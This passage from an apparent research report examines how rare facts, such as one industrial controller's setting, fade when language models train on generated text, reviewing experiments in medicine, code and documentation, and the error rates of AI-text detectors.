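Suresh and colleagues describe forgetting as slow, which is true for common items. They expect "relatively frequent words and phrases" to last through very many rounds. The time it takes to forget an item rises roughly in proportion to its number of mentions. An item with 300 mentions has an even chance of surviving about 860 rounds, which would take more than eight centuries at one new model a year. The estimates held up well when Suresh and colleagues tested them on a Wikipedia corpus, using simple models that count short sequences of words.

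Under the same formula, rare items disappear quickly. An item with three mentions has about a one-half chance of surviving seven rounds. The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so adding a trillion tokens about other subjects would not make the setting last longer.

Discussions of total collapse, in which only one item is left, can make it easy to miss how fast rare material disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that in the same kind of process, the number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They conclude that, with real training corpora, people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse begin. That is a good reason not to worry about total collapse, but a fact that appears in three documents could disappear within a decade.

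False values that compete with the true one are likely to outlast it. After three years, the controller example has twelve generated mentions of the setting. If all twelve gave the same wrong value and full replacement started then, that value would have an 87% chance of surviving ten rounds, compared with 40% for the correct one.

An average over many imagined runs would also be misleading, because it hides the runs that lose the setting entirely. The expected number of correct mentions stays at three throughout, since the runs that keep it average about seven mentions after ten rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should consider what happens in a single sequence of models, because developers cannot afford to train many sequences and average them.

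### Whether the calculation is too gloomy

The survival figures are optimistic in one respect. Kandpal and colleagues found that models learn rare facts less well than common ones, so models probably mention rare facts less often than their training text does. If each model mentions the setting only 80% as often as its training text does, the extended calculation gives a survival chance of about 35% after five rounds and 11% after ten.

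In another respect, the figures are far too pessimistic, because developers do not throw away all the human-written text. If the three original documents stay in the corpus, the setting cannot disappear from it, even if no model ever mentions it again. It can only become more diluted, which is a milder danger, at least if the added text does not contradict the original. According to the formula from Gu and colleagues, a model about seven times as large could compensate for the dilution even if nine generated sets of the same size were added with no new mentions.

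But human-written text can accumulate overall while the text on one subject does not. For example, the site that hosts the only scan of a manual may go offline, or a filter may discard the scan. Losing three particular documents would hardly affect the total amount of text on the web, but for the controller's setting it would amount to replacement.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who are generally sceptical about collapse, forecast that real tail data "will be lost, but how many and how quickly is unclear". They also point out that researchers have studied accumulation mainly through average error, and have not connected it to other definitions of collapse such as the loss of tails. The best evidence against collapse therefore concerns the wrong quantity for a sparse domain, and there is no comparable measurement of how often facts found in only two or three documents survive under realistic accumulation.

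### The supply of fresh text

In the original experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, no new real text arrived after the first round. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a more hopeful case, in which each round adds both new real data and new generated data to everything collected so far. They prove that the model's output keeps getting closer to the real distribution. Apart from a logarithmic factor in one special case, the distance after t rounds is at most

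constant × t^(−min(p, α))

where α is the real share of the new data in each round, and p describes how quickly the model would learn from real data alone. If α is larger than p, generated data does not slow the guaranteed rate of learning. If α is smaller, the supply of real data sets the limit.

For simple statistical estimates, p is typically one half. In that case, if more than half of the new data is real, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The controller gains two authentic documents and twenty generated pages a year, so the real share, α, is 1/11, and halving the bound would take 2^11, or 2,048, times as many rounds. For pages that mention the setting, α is about 1/29, and the bound would barely fall in a lifetime.

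These are limits on what the theorem guarantees, so actual learning could be faster. The result also concerns the distance between whole distributions, not the accuracy of any one fact. Still, it suggests that a small, steady supply of fresh text may allow learning to continue in principle but be far too little to make it useful.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters over 50 rounds. With no real text, variety fell almost to zero and the model got steadily worse at predicting real Wikipedia articles. With 10% real text in each round, variety held up and the predictions kept improving. The researchers continued training the same model instead of starting again each round, which may have helped it retain what it had learned. They acknowledge that the usual training objective for language models does not directly satisfy the assumptions of their theorem.

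About 9% of the new documents on the controller are authentic, and they contain about 11% of the new words. Both figures are close to the 10% that worked in the experiment, so a model could remain fluent and varied on the subject in general. It could still lose information about the setting, which appears in an authentic document only about once every seven years.

If a field produces no new authentic text, α is zero and the theorem no longer applies. The regression result for accumulation suggests that average error would stay within a limit if the original text remained and the errors in the generated text were independent. It does not imply that the model would improve.

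How serious this is depends on whether the field is still changing. The settings of a discontinued controller are fixed, so one correct page can cover them all, and keeping that page probably matters more than finding new ones. In a field that is still developing, people have to write about new facts, or models will have nothing accurate to learn them from.

Text written by a person counts as "real" in the sense of the theorem only if it comes from the distribution the model is supposed to learn. Wang and colleagues show that if fresh data has a constant bias, the models converge on the biased distribution. If engineers copied the wrong setting from generated pages into their own notes, those notes would help preserve the error.

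### How little real text is enough

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives good evidence that a little real data can prevent the worst outcome in a simple case, but it does not establish that 1% is enough to preserve rare facts in language models. Its statement that "even 1% real data changes the qualitative picture" comes from an analysis of bell curves, in which pure replacement drives the models away from the original distribution. Caswell (2026) also suggests that the problem is nearly solved, writing in the Tom's Guide article *The internet is full of AI slop* that "even tiny amounts of real human data" may keep AI from degrading itself.

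Other work from the same year disagrees. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough, and concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work had implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists studies in which mixing real and synthetic data caused serious harm, reduced it, avoided it entirely or even helped. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions and assumptions. A small share of real data can stop error from growing without limit and still leave the model worse than it would have been with real data alone.

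Extending the survival calculation gives a rough estimate of how a small share of real text would affect the controller's setting. Suppose each round's training text is the same size as the original corpus, and that 1% of it is a fresh random sample of real text while the rest comes from the previous model. The real text would then mention the setting about once every 33 rounds. The setting could therefore always return after disappearing, but in the long run it would appear in the training text in only about 22% of rounds. With 10% real text, it would appear in about 70% of rounds, and with only real text, in about 95%.

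So "very little real data prevents collapse" can be true of the model as a whole even though the setting is missing most of the time. The calculation assumes that developers draw the real text at random, but they could instead choose to include the forty authentic documents in every round. All three mentions would then be present each time, even if those documents were a tiny fraction of the corpus.

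## Training on generated text in specialised fields

Calculations of how long a rare fact survives assume that a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training text. Experiments with real models in medicine, software documentation and programming give a better idea of what specialised text loses, although most of them use harsher conditions than a developer would. Other experiments have found that generated text improves a model. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what source material the model that generated the text was given, whether the original text stayed in the training set, and what the researchers measured.

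### Medical notes and reports

The most detailed test comes from medicine. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used 216,307 chest X-ray reports, 790 clinical notes from several branches of medicine, and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients at a Beijing hospital. They trained GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters, on the X-ray reports and clinical notes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a much newer model with 8 billion parameters, on the glaucoma notes.

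The first model was trained on the real text and then generated a synthetic dataset. In each of four later rounds, the researchers went back to the original pretrained model and trained it only on the previous round's output, which fully replaced the real text. Because they restarted each time, any damage had to come from the text, not from repeatedly training the same weights.

The table gives the results for the 790 clinical notes.

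| Round | Distinct medical terms | Distinct words | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 18,970 | 17.48 |
| 1 | 464 | 18,258 | 80.72 |
| 2 | 379 | 10,988 | 213.61 |
| 3 | 303 | 7,494 | 440.49 |
| 4 | 222 | 5,850 | 786.62 |

At a perplexity of 17.48, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 5.7%, compared with about 0.13% at 786.62. The later models were therefore far worse at predicting real notes. However, perplexity also reflects layout, abbreviations and style, so it does not measure how much medical knowledge they had lost. The count of medical terms is a closer measure of that loss.

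In the first round, the number of distinct medical terms fell by 29%, but the number of distinct words fell by less than 4%, so a check of the overall vocabulary alone would have shown little change. Some of the early loss of medical terms occurred because the synthetic text was shorter. The paper's ratios of distinct words to total words imply that the real notes contained about 447,000 words and the first synthetic set only about 260,000. But the later sets were slightly longer than the first, and the number of distinct medical terms still fell from 464 to 222.

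Medical terms disappeared faster than chance alone would suggest. They made up about 2.4% of the real notes, so the average term appeared about 16 times. By the formula from Suresh and colleagues, a term with 16 mentions would almost certainly survive four rounds. The comparison is loose because many terms were presumably much rarer than the average. But it fits the idea that rare terms appear less often in a model's output than in its training text, which speeds up the loss.

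In the X-ray reports, the number of distinct words fell from 12,078 to about 200, and 95% of the final reports followed a narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures did not appear in the reports sampled from the last round, though pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts, which are more common, still did. A model in this state could still write a normal-looking report, much as a model that had lost one industrial controller's setting could still describe such controllers in general.

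The larger model failed differently. Across the rounds, the number of distinct words in the glaucoma notes rose from 11,195 to 37,456, but most of the new words were unrelated to medicine. The frequency of terms for glaucoma subtypes, which doctors use to choose a treatment, fell by more than three quarters. The researchers had set the model to avoid repeating itself, which may have encouraged the irrelevant words. They also trained only a small set of added weights, using 800 notes, so the test is weak evidence of what an 8-billion-parameter model would retain after full training.

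### False reassurance

In a separate test, He and colleagues used a model that writes reports directly from X-rays by combining an image-reading network with Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In every round, they showed the model the same 9,781 real X-rays but trained it to produce the previous round's reports. The rate at which reports stated "no acute findings" when serious disease was present rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, and the vocabulary shrank from 8,186 distinct words to 94.

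Accurate input was therefore not enough to keep the output accurate. Training rewarded the model for matching the generated reports, and once those reports became nearly identical, it could match them without using the image.

The exact rates are less certain than the general decline. The researchers detected diseases by searching the reports for keywords, and the results for collapsed lungs conflict. In one analysis, detection fell from 82% to 30%, while in another, the final model reported a collapsed lung in 95.2% of all images. The model also generated its reports with beam search, which probably sped up the loss of variety.

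A report that wrongly gives the all-clear is an example of knowledge collapse, in which a model's writing stays fluent after its facts have become unreliable. Myakala and colleagues call this a "fluency-versus-facts divergence". But fluency does not always outlast accuracy. In the 790 clinical notes, a coherence score fell from 0.0598 to 0.0100, and by the last round, consecutive sentences had almost no topic in common. A doctor would notice that immediately, so the danger is probably greatest in the early rounds, when rare terms are already disappearing but the text still reads well.

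### What the physicians changed

He and colleagues also asked two physicians to edit 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use. Four models had each written one summary for each of 25 patients, and the physicians did not know which model had written which. In this test, the first model had trained on real summaries and the other three on generated ones.

The physicians changed 56.8% of the first model's text and 65.4% of the second's. For the third and fourth models, they changed 87.6% on average and kept less than 22% of the original content, so writing from scratch would have been about as quick.

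The first figure is also a reason for caution, because the physicians had to rewrite more than half of the text even when the model had trained only on real summaries. A hospital would now use a much better model, which might decline more slowly.

He and colleagues argue, plausibly, that busy doctors would let unsafe but fluent text through, but the review did not test this. Its two physicians were told to correct everything, so the results show how much was wrong with the summaries but not how much a hurried reader would miss.

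### Three remedies

To test remedies, the researchers trained GPT-2 over four rounds on sets of 5,000 X-ray reports. The simplest remedy was to include a fresh sample of real reports in each round. The final model's perplexity on real text was 211.5 with no real reports, 8.19 with 25% real reports, 6.81 with 50%, and 6.21 with 75%. The starting model's perplexity was about 5.4, so by this measure, keeping a quarter of the reports real prevented nearly all of the damage.

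Including 25% real reports did not preserve the variety of the model's output. After four rounds, its predictions had nearly recovered on average, but its own reports contained only 43 distinct words, with almost the entire vocabulary still missing. This is direct evidence that an average can look good while rare material disappears, and it partly explains why He and colleagues recommend keeping at least 50% to 75% of the text real.

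Another remedy was to generate more text, increasing the set to 25,000 reports by the last round. Perplexity on real text rose from 211.5 to 346.6, and the researchers concluded that the extra synthetic text had made the model worse. The difference may be partly noise, because the 211.5 figure has a spread of plus or minus 209. The larger set also contained more distinct words (84 against 62) and more medical terms (30 against 18), but this was still fewer than half of the original 68 medical terms, so generating more text was at best a very weak remedy.

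The researchers also tried filtering, using another model to measure how closely each generated report resembled the real ones and keeping the closest three quarters. Among the real reports, they favoured the most unusual half. With 25% real reports, filtering raised the number of distinct words from 43 to 93 but barely changed perplexity (8.09 against 8.19). Favouring unusual documents makes sense for keeping rare facts, but a developer must first work out which documents are real.

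This applies mainly to small models that train on nothing but recent output. A developer who pretrains on trillions of tokens still has the old records, if they were ever available, and He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual. Generated text is more likely to replace human writing among new records. When a doctor signs a generated report, nobody writes a second one by hand, so later models can train only on the generated account of that X-ray.

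### Software documentation

Technical prose also loses variety when models train on generated text. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 short passages from the documentation of software such as Python, Kubernetes and PostgreSQL. OPT-125m, the small model that Shumailov and colleagues used, wrote a continuation of each passage, and the next model trained only on the continuations. The experiment ran for 50 rounds.

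To measure variety, the researchers asked each model the same set of questions and converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated, on a logarithmic scale, the volume over which the lists were spread. The volume is small when the answers all have similar meanings, because their lists are close together.

When the researchers restarted from the original weights each round, the measure fell by 139 in the first five rounds and then levelled off, ending 151 below its starting value. Averaged over 384 dimensions, that drop leaves about two thirds of the original variance in a typical dimension. When they kept training the same weights from round to round, the measure fluctuated but ended 1,537 below its starting value, which leaves less than 2% of the original variance in a typical dimension.

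Continued training of the same weights therefore did much more damage than the generated text alone. The medical experiments avoided this problem because they restarted each time. Pretraining each new model from scratch also more closely resembles the milder case, so the risk is greater for developers who keep updating an existing model with new web text.

Even with restarts, the answers became more repetitive. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 73% to 33%, and from 72% to 25% when training continued on the same weights. But Gu, Pang and colleagues measured variety, not accuracy, and a model that describes every database setting in the same way might still give the right values.

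### Computer code

Accuracy is easier to test in computer code, because researchers can run a program and see whether it works. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested four models of 1.1 billion to 7 billion parameters this way. In each round, each model wrote many programs, and the researchers selected 5,000 of them to train it on. After five rounds, all four models solved fewer test problems than at the start, whichever selection method the researchers used.

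Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B initially succeeded in 37.2% of its attempts at problems on one standard test. After five rounds of training on generated programs without any selection, its success rate fell to 4.3%. Keeping only programs that compiled, meaning the computer could interpret them as valid code, raised the final rate to 9.8%. Letting the model choose the programs it rated highest raised it to 12.2%.

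The compilation check improved the training set. In the last round, 89.8% of the programs it accepted would run, compared with 33.4% without a check. But a program can run and still calculate the wrong thing, just as a clear, well-organised web page can give the wrong setting for a controller. None of the checks tested whether a program solved its assigned problem, so the experiment does not rule out that good tests would have stopped the decline.

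Self-review was also unreliable. In the clearest case, the model's ratings of its own programs rose while the programs got worse. Song and colleagues prove that if a model gives the same rating to everything it is likely to write, selecting by that rating is equivalent to not selecting at all. If a model had never learned the right value for the controller, asking it to check its own page would accomplish little unless it had the manual.

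### Factual recall as new text arrives

The medical and software experiments supplied no new human text in their basic versions. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025, *FORTIFAI*) added new human text in every round and tested factual recall directly. They divided a set of Wikipedia articles into equal parts and trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the first part. In each later round, the latest model regenerated all the older text, and the researchers added one new part unaltered. By the last round, about a sixth of the training text was human-written.

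Their test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences. For an article about an album by the metal band Slayer, one sentence states that the album was the band's second collaboration with the producer Rick Rubin, and the other that it was the first. A model that guessed would score 50%.

Over the six stages, the model's score on the first part of the text fell from 80.3% to 64.3%, so it lost more than half its advantage over guessing. Its score on all parts together rose from 64.0% to 69.2%. The overall test includes material the first model had not yet seen, so the newly learned facts more than made up for the lost ones. Gemma-3-1b, a similar-sized model from Google, fell from 78.5% to 65.2% on the first part and rose slightly overall, from 67.7% to 68.1%.

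For a thinly documented field, the score on the old text is more relevant. If nobody writes anything new about a discontinued controller, its forty documents are like the first part of the Wikipedia text. Models' general knowledge could improve from year to year while their answers about the controller got worse.

The regenerated versions replaced the older text, so this is not accumulation in the usual sense. It resembles the controller's manual going offline and leaving only rewritten versions, then rewrites of those. Some of the decline may also be ordinary forgetting, since the researchers kept training the same weights on new material. They aimed to compare training methods, and their results do not separate these causes.

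The evidence that models lose facts before fluency is mixed here too. On the Wikipedia text, Llama's score on a grammar test fell from 75.1% to 63.3%, so its command of language declined along with its recall. With everyday reasoning and arithmetic problems added to the training text, the grammar score fell much less, from 76.3% to 72.1%, while recall of the first part fell from 82.8% to 66.0%.

As a partial remedy, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues propose ignoring any token that the model already predicts with more than 90% confidence. A model tends to be more confident about text it wrote itself, so this reduces the influence of generated text without anyone having to identify it. With this change, Llama's final score on the first part was 68.2% instead of 64.3%.

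In principle, the method suits the controller well. If a model gave the value from newer controllers a probability above 90%, generated pages that repeated it would no longer raise that probability. The manual's value would have a low probability, so it would keep its full effect on training. But the measured gain is under four percentage points, and the researchers did not test the method on text with conflicting facts.

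### Gains from a model's own output

Training on unchecked generated text can also help. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B write about 5 million tokens without a prompt, then gently trained the model on them. The model improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, although some of the gains faded with further training. An equal amount of ordinary human-written text did not produce the same improvement.

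The effect depended on the model. Llama-3.2-1B improved only on some multiple-choice tests, made no progress in mathematics and got considerably worse at writing code. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens abilities a model already has but does not reliably create missing ones.

The source of the text also mattered. The small Qwen model learned most from its own output, less from the output of a larger model in the same series, and even less from the output of Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently. Text from Llama helped least and often did harm. Generated pages on the web come from many models, so a developer who collects them by accident has little reason to expect the same benefits.

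Training a model on its own output can also reduce its recall of its original training text, a loss that would not appear in a test of reasoning. The researchers gave two other models the first 50 tokens of passages from their training text and counted how many passages they could continue word for word. Pythia-6.9B could continue about 540 passages of ordinary text before training on its own output and about 34 afterwards, while its score on a test of science questions rose by about 2.5 percentage points.

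Alemohammad and colleagues present this loss of exact wording as an advantage. It is one if the passages are private emails, but it may be a disadvantage if they come from the only manual for a machine. A model can lose the wording of a sentence and keep the fact, and the researchers did not test whether this happened. But a model that has learned a machine setting only as part of one sentence could well lose the setting along with the sentence.

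These gains are compatible with the losses in medicine. The Qwen experiment used one round of self-training and measured general skills, while the medical experiment used four rounds and counted rare terms. A model could become better at reasoning about a fault in the controller while becoming worse at recalling the values it needs for that reasoning.

### Restating an authoritative document

In source-grounded generation, someone gives a model an authoritative document and asks it to restate the contents, so the facts come from the document rather than the model's memory. The results may look like any other generated page, but they can help a later model learn material that the original states only once or twice.

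Suppose the controller's manual gives the loss-of-contact setting in one sentence. Training on that sentence makes a model more likely to produce the right value after those particular words, but it may do little to help the model answer a technician who asks why a valve closed a few seconds after the network failed. A model with access to the manual could restate the fact as an answer to that question, a row in a table, a step in a troubleshooting guide and a comparison with another setting. Each version connects the value to different words, so a later model trained on them can recall it from more kinds of prompt.

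Restating a fact also means that a model encounters it more often and that it makes up a larger share of the training text. The condensed biographies that Gu, Lyu and colleagues added to their training text helped in this way, even though they contained no new facts.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* supports the same conclusion. It compares two kinds of synthetic text, and only the kind written without a source document showed signs of collapse. Knowing that a page is synthetic is therefore a poor guide to whether training on it will help or harm a model.

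### Why restating cannot supply a missing fact

Restating a document cannot supply a fact that is missing from it. Information theory has a general result, the data-processing inequality, that makes this precise. Let F be the fact, and let I stand for the amount of information, in bits, that one thing carries about another. If a model writes pages using only a document and what it has already learned, then

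I(F; pages) ≤ I(F; document and model)

If the manual gives one of eight equally likely values for a setting, twenty restatements of it still carry only three bits of information in total, though the repetition makes the value easier to learn. If the manual omits the value and the model generating the text has never learned it, the generated pages carry no information about it, however many there are. Any value they state is a guess with a one-in-eight chance of being right.

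Within this limit, a page can still state what a document only implies. If the manual says that the controller checks for contact once a second and gives up after a certain number of failed checks, a restatement can give the total delay in seconds, which may be much easier for a later model to use. But any error in the manual, even a misprint, would carry over into every page that relies on it.

The inequality does not guarantee that the writing model uses the document, either. In another test, He and colleagues had GPT-2 models write discharge instructions from real lists of diagnoses and medications. The lists stayed accurate in every round, but the models were trained on instructions that earlier models had generated. Useful content, such as when to take a medicine or return for a check-up, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words. As with the X-rays, the models made less use of an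 accurate source because their training examples reflected it less and less.

Those models were small and had been through several rounds of damage. A current model working from a manual would probably do far better. Yu and colleagues, for example, generated fairly accurate articles from web pages. Even so, anyone who produces training text this way needs to compare a sample of it with the source.

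### Twenty pages with the manual and twenty without

About twenty generated pages about the controller appear each year, and about four of them mention the loss-of-contact setting. If the writing model lacks the manual and gives the value from newer controllers, the text available for training after a year contains three true mentions and four false ones. If it has the manual and copies the value correctly, there are seven true mentions and no false ones. The number of generated pages and their share of all pages about the controller are the same in both cases.

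Someone who set out to help could raise the number of true mentions well above seven. If all twenty pages covered the setting, there would be 23. A developer who repeated each document seven times would then expose the model to the value 161 times instead of 21. That is more than the 100 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, although it doesn't guarantee that a large model would learn the value from a corpus of trillions of tokens. The pages would also have to differ enough in wording to avoid being removed as near-copies.

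A few copying errors would not undo the benefit. If the model gave the wrong value on one page in twenty, about 22 of the 23 mentions would still be right. Errors would matter more if later pages drew on earlier generated ones instead of the manual. With a 5% chance of a new error at each step and no corrections, the chance of the value being right would fall to about 77% after five steps and 60% after ten, but it would stay at 95% if every page drew directly on the manual.

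The manual should not be the only source. If one of the service bulletins corrected a value in it, twenty pages based on the manual alone would spread the outdated value and outnumber the bulletin. Giving the model all forty authentic documents would reduce that risk, provided it could identify the later of two conflicting values.

Some questions would remain unanswered even then. For example, the forty documents may not explain how the controller behaves with network equipment released after the controller was discontinued. A model could write a convincing page on the subject, and readers might trust it because everything else on the page agreed with the manual. To find out, someone would have to connect the equipment, test it and record the results.

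## Detecting and filtering generated text when genuine text is scarce

A generated page about the controller can help later models if the model that wrote it had the manual, and can mislead them if it didn't. A developer who finds the page in a web crawl usually can't tell whether the model had the manual, or even whether a person wrote the page. Detectors estimate from the text alone whether a model wrote it. In a thinly documented field, a detector also has to avoid flagging genuine documents as generated, because there are so few to lose.

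### How detectors work

Likelihood-based detectors measure how predictable a text is. Language models tend to choose words that other language models would rate as probable, while people's choices are less predictable. The simplest method, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it, averages the log probability a language model gives each token and treats a high average as a sign of generated text. Binoculars, a more refined method, compares the scores of two closely related models. These methods don't need examples of generated text. But standard wording is predictable whoever writes it, so a safety warning that appears in hundreds of manuals may well look generated.

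Researchers build trained classifiers by collecting human texts, having language models write similar ones, and training a classifier to tell them apart. Pangram, the detector used for several of the web estimates, works this way. Its developers match human texts with very similar generated ones, presumably so that it learns differences in style rather than subject. GPTZero, a commercial rival, is also a trained classifier.

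Both kinds of detector score a text, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the text counts as generated. A lower threshold catches more generated text but raises the false-positive rate, the share of human-written documents that the detector marks as generated.

### Error rates in English

Pangram's maker claims 99.98% accuracy on generated text, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). In an independent test on easy cases, Allaham and Diakopoulos tried Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts and on texts written entirely by recent models, and neither detector made a mistake. However, a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on a sample of 200.

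Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. It flagged only one, a false-positive rate of 0.02%. They also had 23 models reduce 400 abstracts to their key points and expand those points into new abstracts. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's versions as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model. Pangram has since retired the version they tested, so the current one may do better.

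Most other detectors seem to be weaker than Pangram. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports overall scores of 0.982 for Pangram, 0.909 for GPTZero and 0.897 for Originality.ai, and notes that Originality.ai flags more human text. Four freely available detectors missed more than two thirds of every model's rewrites when Nakajima and Mizuno set them to a 1% false-positive rate.

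Leading detectors also disagree about published news articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* compared two of them, Pangram and GPTZero. Of 500 articles that Pangram had marked as generated, GPTZero classified 108 as human. It flagged 10 of another 500 that Pangram had classified as human. No one knows which detector was right about the disputed articles.

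Some of the disagreement may come from how people count partly generated text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram had low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a detection, but much higher rates when "mixed" counted too. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when low-confidence results also counted. A developer who wants to remove every page with some generated text would therefore lose more human writing.

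### Keeping up with new models

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, setting each to a 1% false-positive rate. A detector trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. For 18 of 20 newer models, detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

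Detectors trained on text from newer models can also fail on text from older ones. Those trained on output from the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A web corpus contains pages from many years, so a developer has to keep detecting the output of models that hardly anyone still uses.

One solution is to run a separate detector for each model and flag a text if any detector flags it. Using all 23 detectors this way caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites, but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on output from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

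### Text with a source, short text and edited text

Detectors are less accurate when the model writes from source material. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular detectors on Wikipedia-style text by GPT-4o. All four were more than 93% accurate on articles it wrote from a title alone. On paragraphs, summaries and rewrites it wrote from source material, accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, where guessing would give 50%.

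In sparse domains, the generated pages that get past a filter may be more accurate than average. In a related test, Quaremba and colleagues measured how well generated opening paragraphs agreed with the facts in the human originals. Paragraphs written with questions about the content and retrieved sources scored 0.38, while those written from titles alone scored 0.05. So a page about the controller that draws on the manual is probably both more accurate and harder to detect than one that a model writes from general knowledge.

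Detectors are less accurate on short passages. When GPT-4o and other models rewrote English text in a neutral style, trained detectors were 64.0% accurate on single sentences and 79.7% on paragraphs. Many web pages are too short to classify at all. Visokay and colleagues could extract at least 500 characters from only 58% of the pages in Common Crawl. A parts listing that gives the wrong value in a single line would probably fall below that limit.

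Style also affects a detector's score, even when the author and content stay the same. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 documents before and after professional editing, using 13 detectors. Editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', and the change was large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13. This could affect technical notes by engineers who write in a second language. In a 2023 test described in Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026), seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English writers as generated, though Schnell cautions that newer systems may behave differently.

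None of these tests used equipment manuals or parameter tables. Pangram's very low false-positive rate was measured on polished abstracts from a single journal, so assuming the same rate for a scanned service bulletin would be risky.

### Other languages and translations

Detectors can wrongly flag genuine documents much more often outside English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) reports that Pangram, GPTZero and two other commercial detectors did not list Kazakh as a supported language in October 2026. Ozaman tested five free, English-trained detectors on human-written Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT, and one flagged 81.4% of them as generated. With their thresholds adjusted to reduce false alarms, the detectors caught at most 1.3% of generated text.

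Ozaman also trained detectors on Kazakh. One wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages but 24.4% of 50-word excerpts, partly because the generated texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones. Manuals and service notes contain many short passages, so detectors could wrongly flag them for the same reason. A more careful combination of methods flagged only 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of text from familiar models, but 61.3% of text from two models built for Kazakh. Ozaman chose the combination's settings after seeing test results, so these figures may be optimistic.

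A modest amount of local data can help a great deal. Ammar, Hadi and Butt (2025), in *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, reached 91.3% accuracy in Urdu after collecting 3,600 texts. They cut longer texts into overlapping pieces before dividing the data into training and test sets, so pieces of the same text may have ended up in both and raised the score.

Machine translations can also be hard to detect. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 could identify them in English, Spanish, Afrikaans and Swahili. Without examples, the models correctly identified 73% to 83% of the human translations in Afrikaans and Swahili, but only 14% to 46% of the machine ones. They mostly classified fluent text as human.

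Trained classifiers did better, especially on passages of up to 300 tokens. On one Afrikaans test set, a classifier's average accuracy across human and machine translations rose from 67% on sentences to 97% on passages. But the classifiers' training data included output from every translation system in the Afrikaans and Swahili tests. The English and Spanish tests also included systems that were not in the training data, and the classifiers caught fewer of the translations from those systems.

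Detection also depended on translation quality. When Yemanberhan and colleagues gave the three large models a few examples, the models flagged about 45% of the worst machine translations but only 15% to 17% of the best. Missing good translations is a fairly harmless error when filtering a corpus. If the only manual for a machine is in Japanese, a good machine translation could be among the most useful English documents about it.

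### Filtering the controller's documents

After eight years, there are 56 authentic documents about the controller and 160 generated pages. If A is the number of authentic documents, G the number of generated pages, f the false-positive rate and c the share of generated pages that the detector catches, then after filtering

authentic share = A(1 − f) / (A(1 − f) + G(1 − c))

The last three rows of the table use the rates that Nakajima and Mizuno measured on abstracts. This assumes that those rates also hold for the controller and that one model wrote all the generated pages.

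| Filter | Authentic documents left | Generated pages left | Authentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 160 | 26% |
| Catches 90%, with 1% false positives | 55 | 16 | 78% |
| Catches 90%, with 20% false positives | 45 | 16 | 74% |
| Pangram, if GPT-5 wrote the pages | 56 | 10 | 84% |
| Pangram, if Muse-Glimmer wrote the pages | 56 | 128 | 30% |
| 23 detectors together, if Muse-Glimmer wrote the pages | 49 | 2 | 96% |

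Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 20% lowers the authentic share only from 78% to 74%. But at 20%, the detector discards about 11 authentic documents, some of which may have been the only sources for certain facts. The 23 detectors together produce the purest collection in the table but discard about seven authentic documents. A developer who checked only how much generated text remained would not notice these losses.

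A detector with a 20% false-positive rate has a one-in-five chance of removing a fact that appears in only one document. The loss-of-contact setting is safer, since about four authentic documents would mention it by then. If the detector's errors were independent, it would remove all four only about one time in 600. But they probably aren't, because a detector that mistakes one terse service bulletin for generated text is likely to do the same to others in that format.

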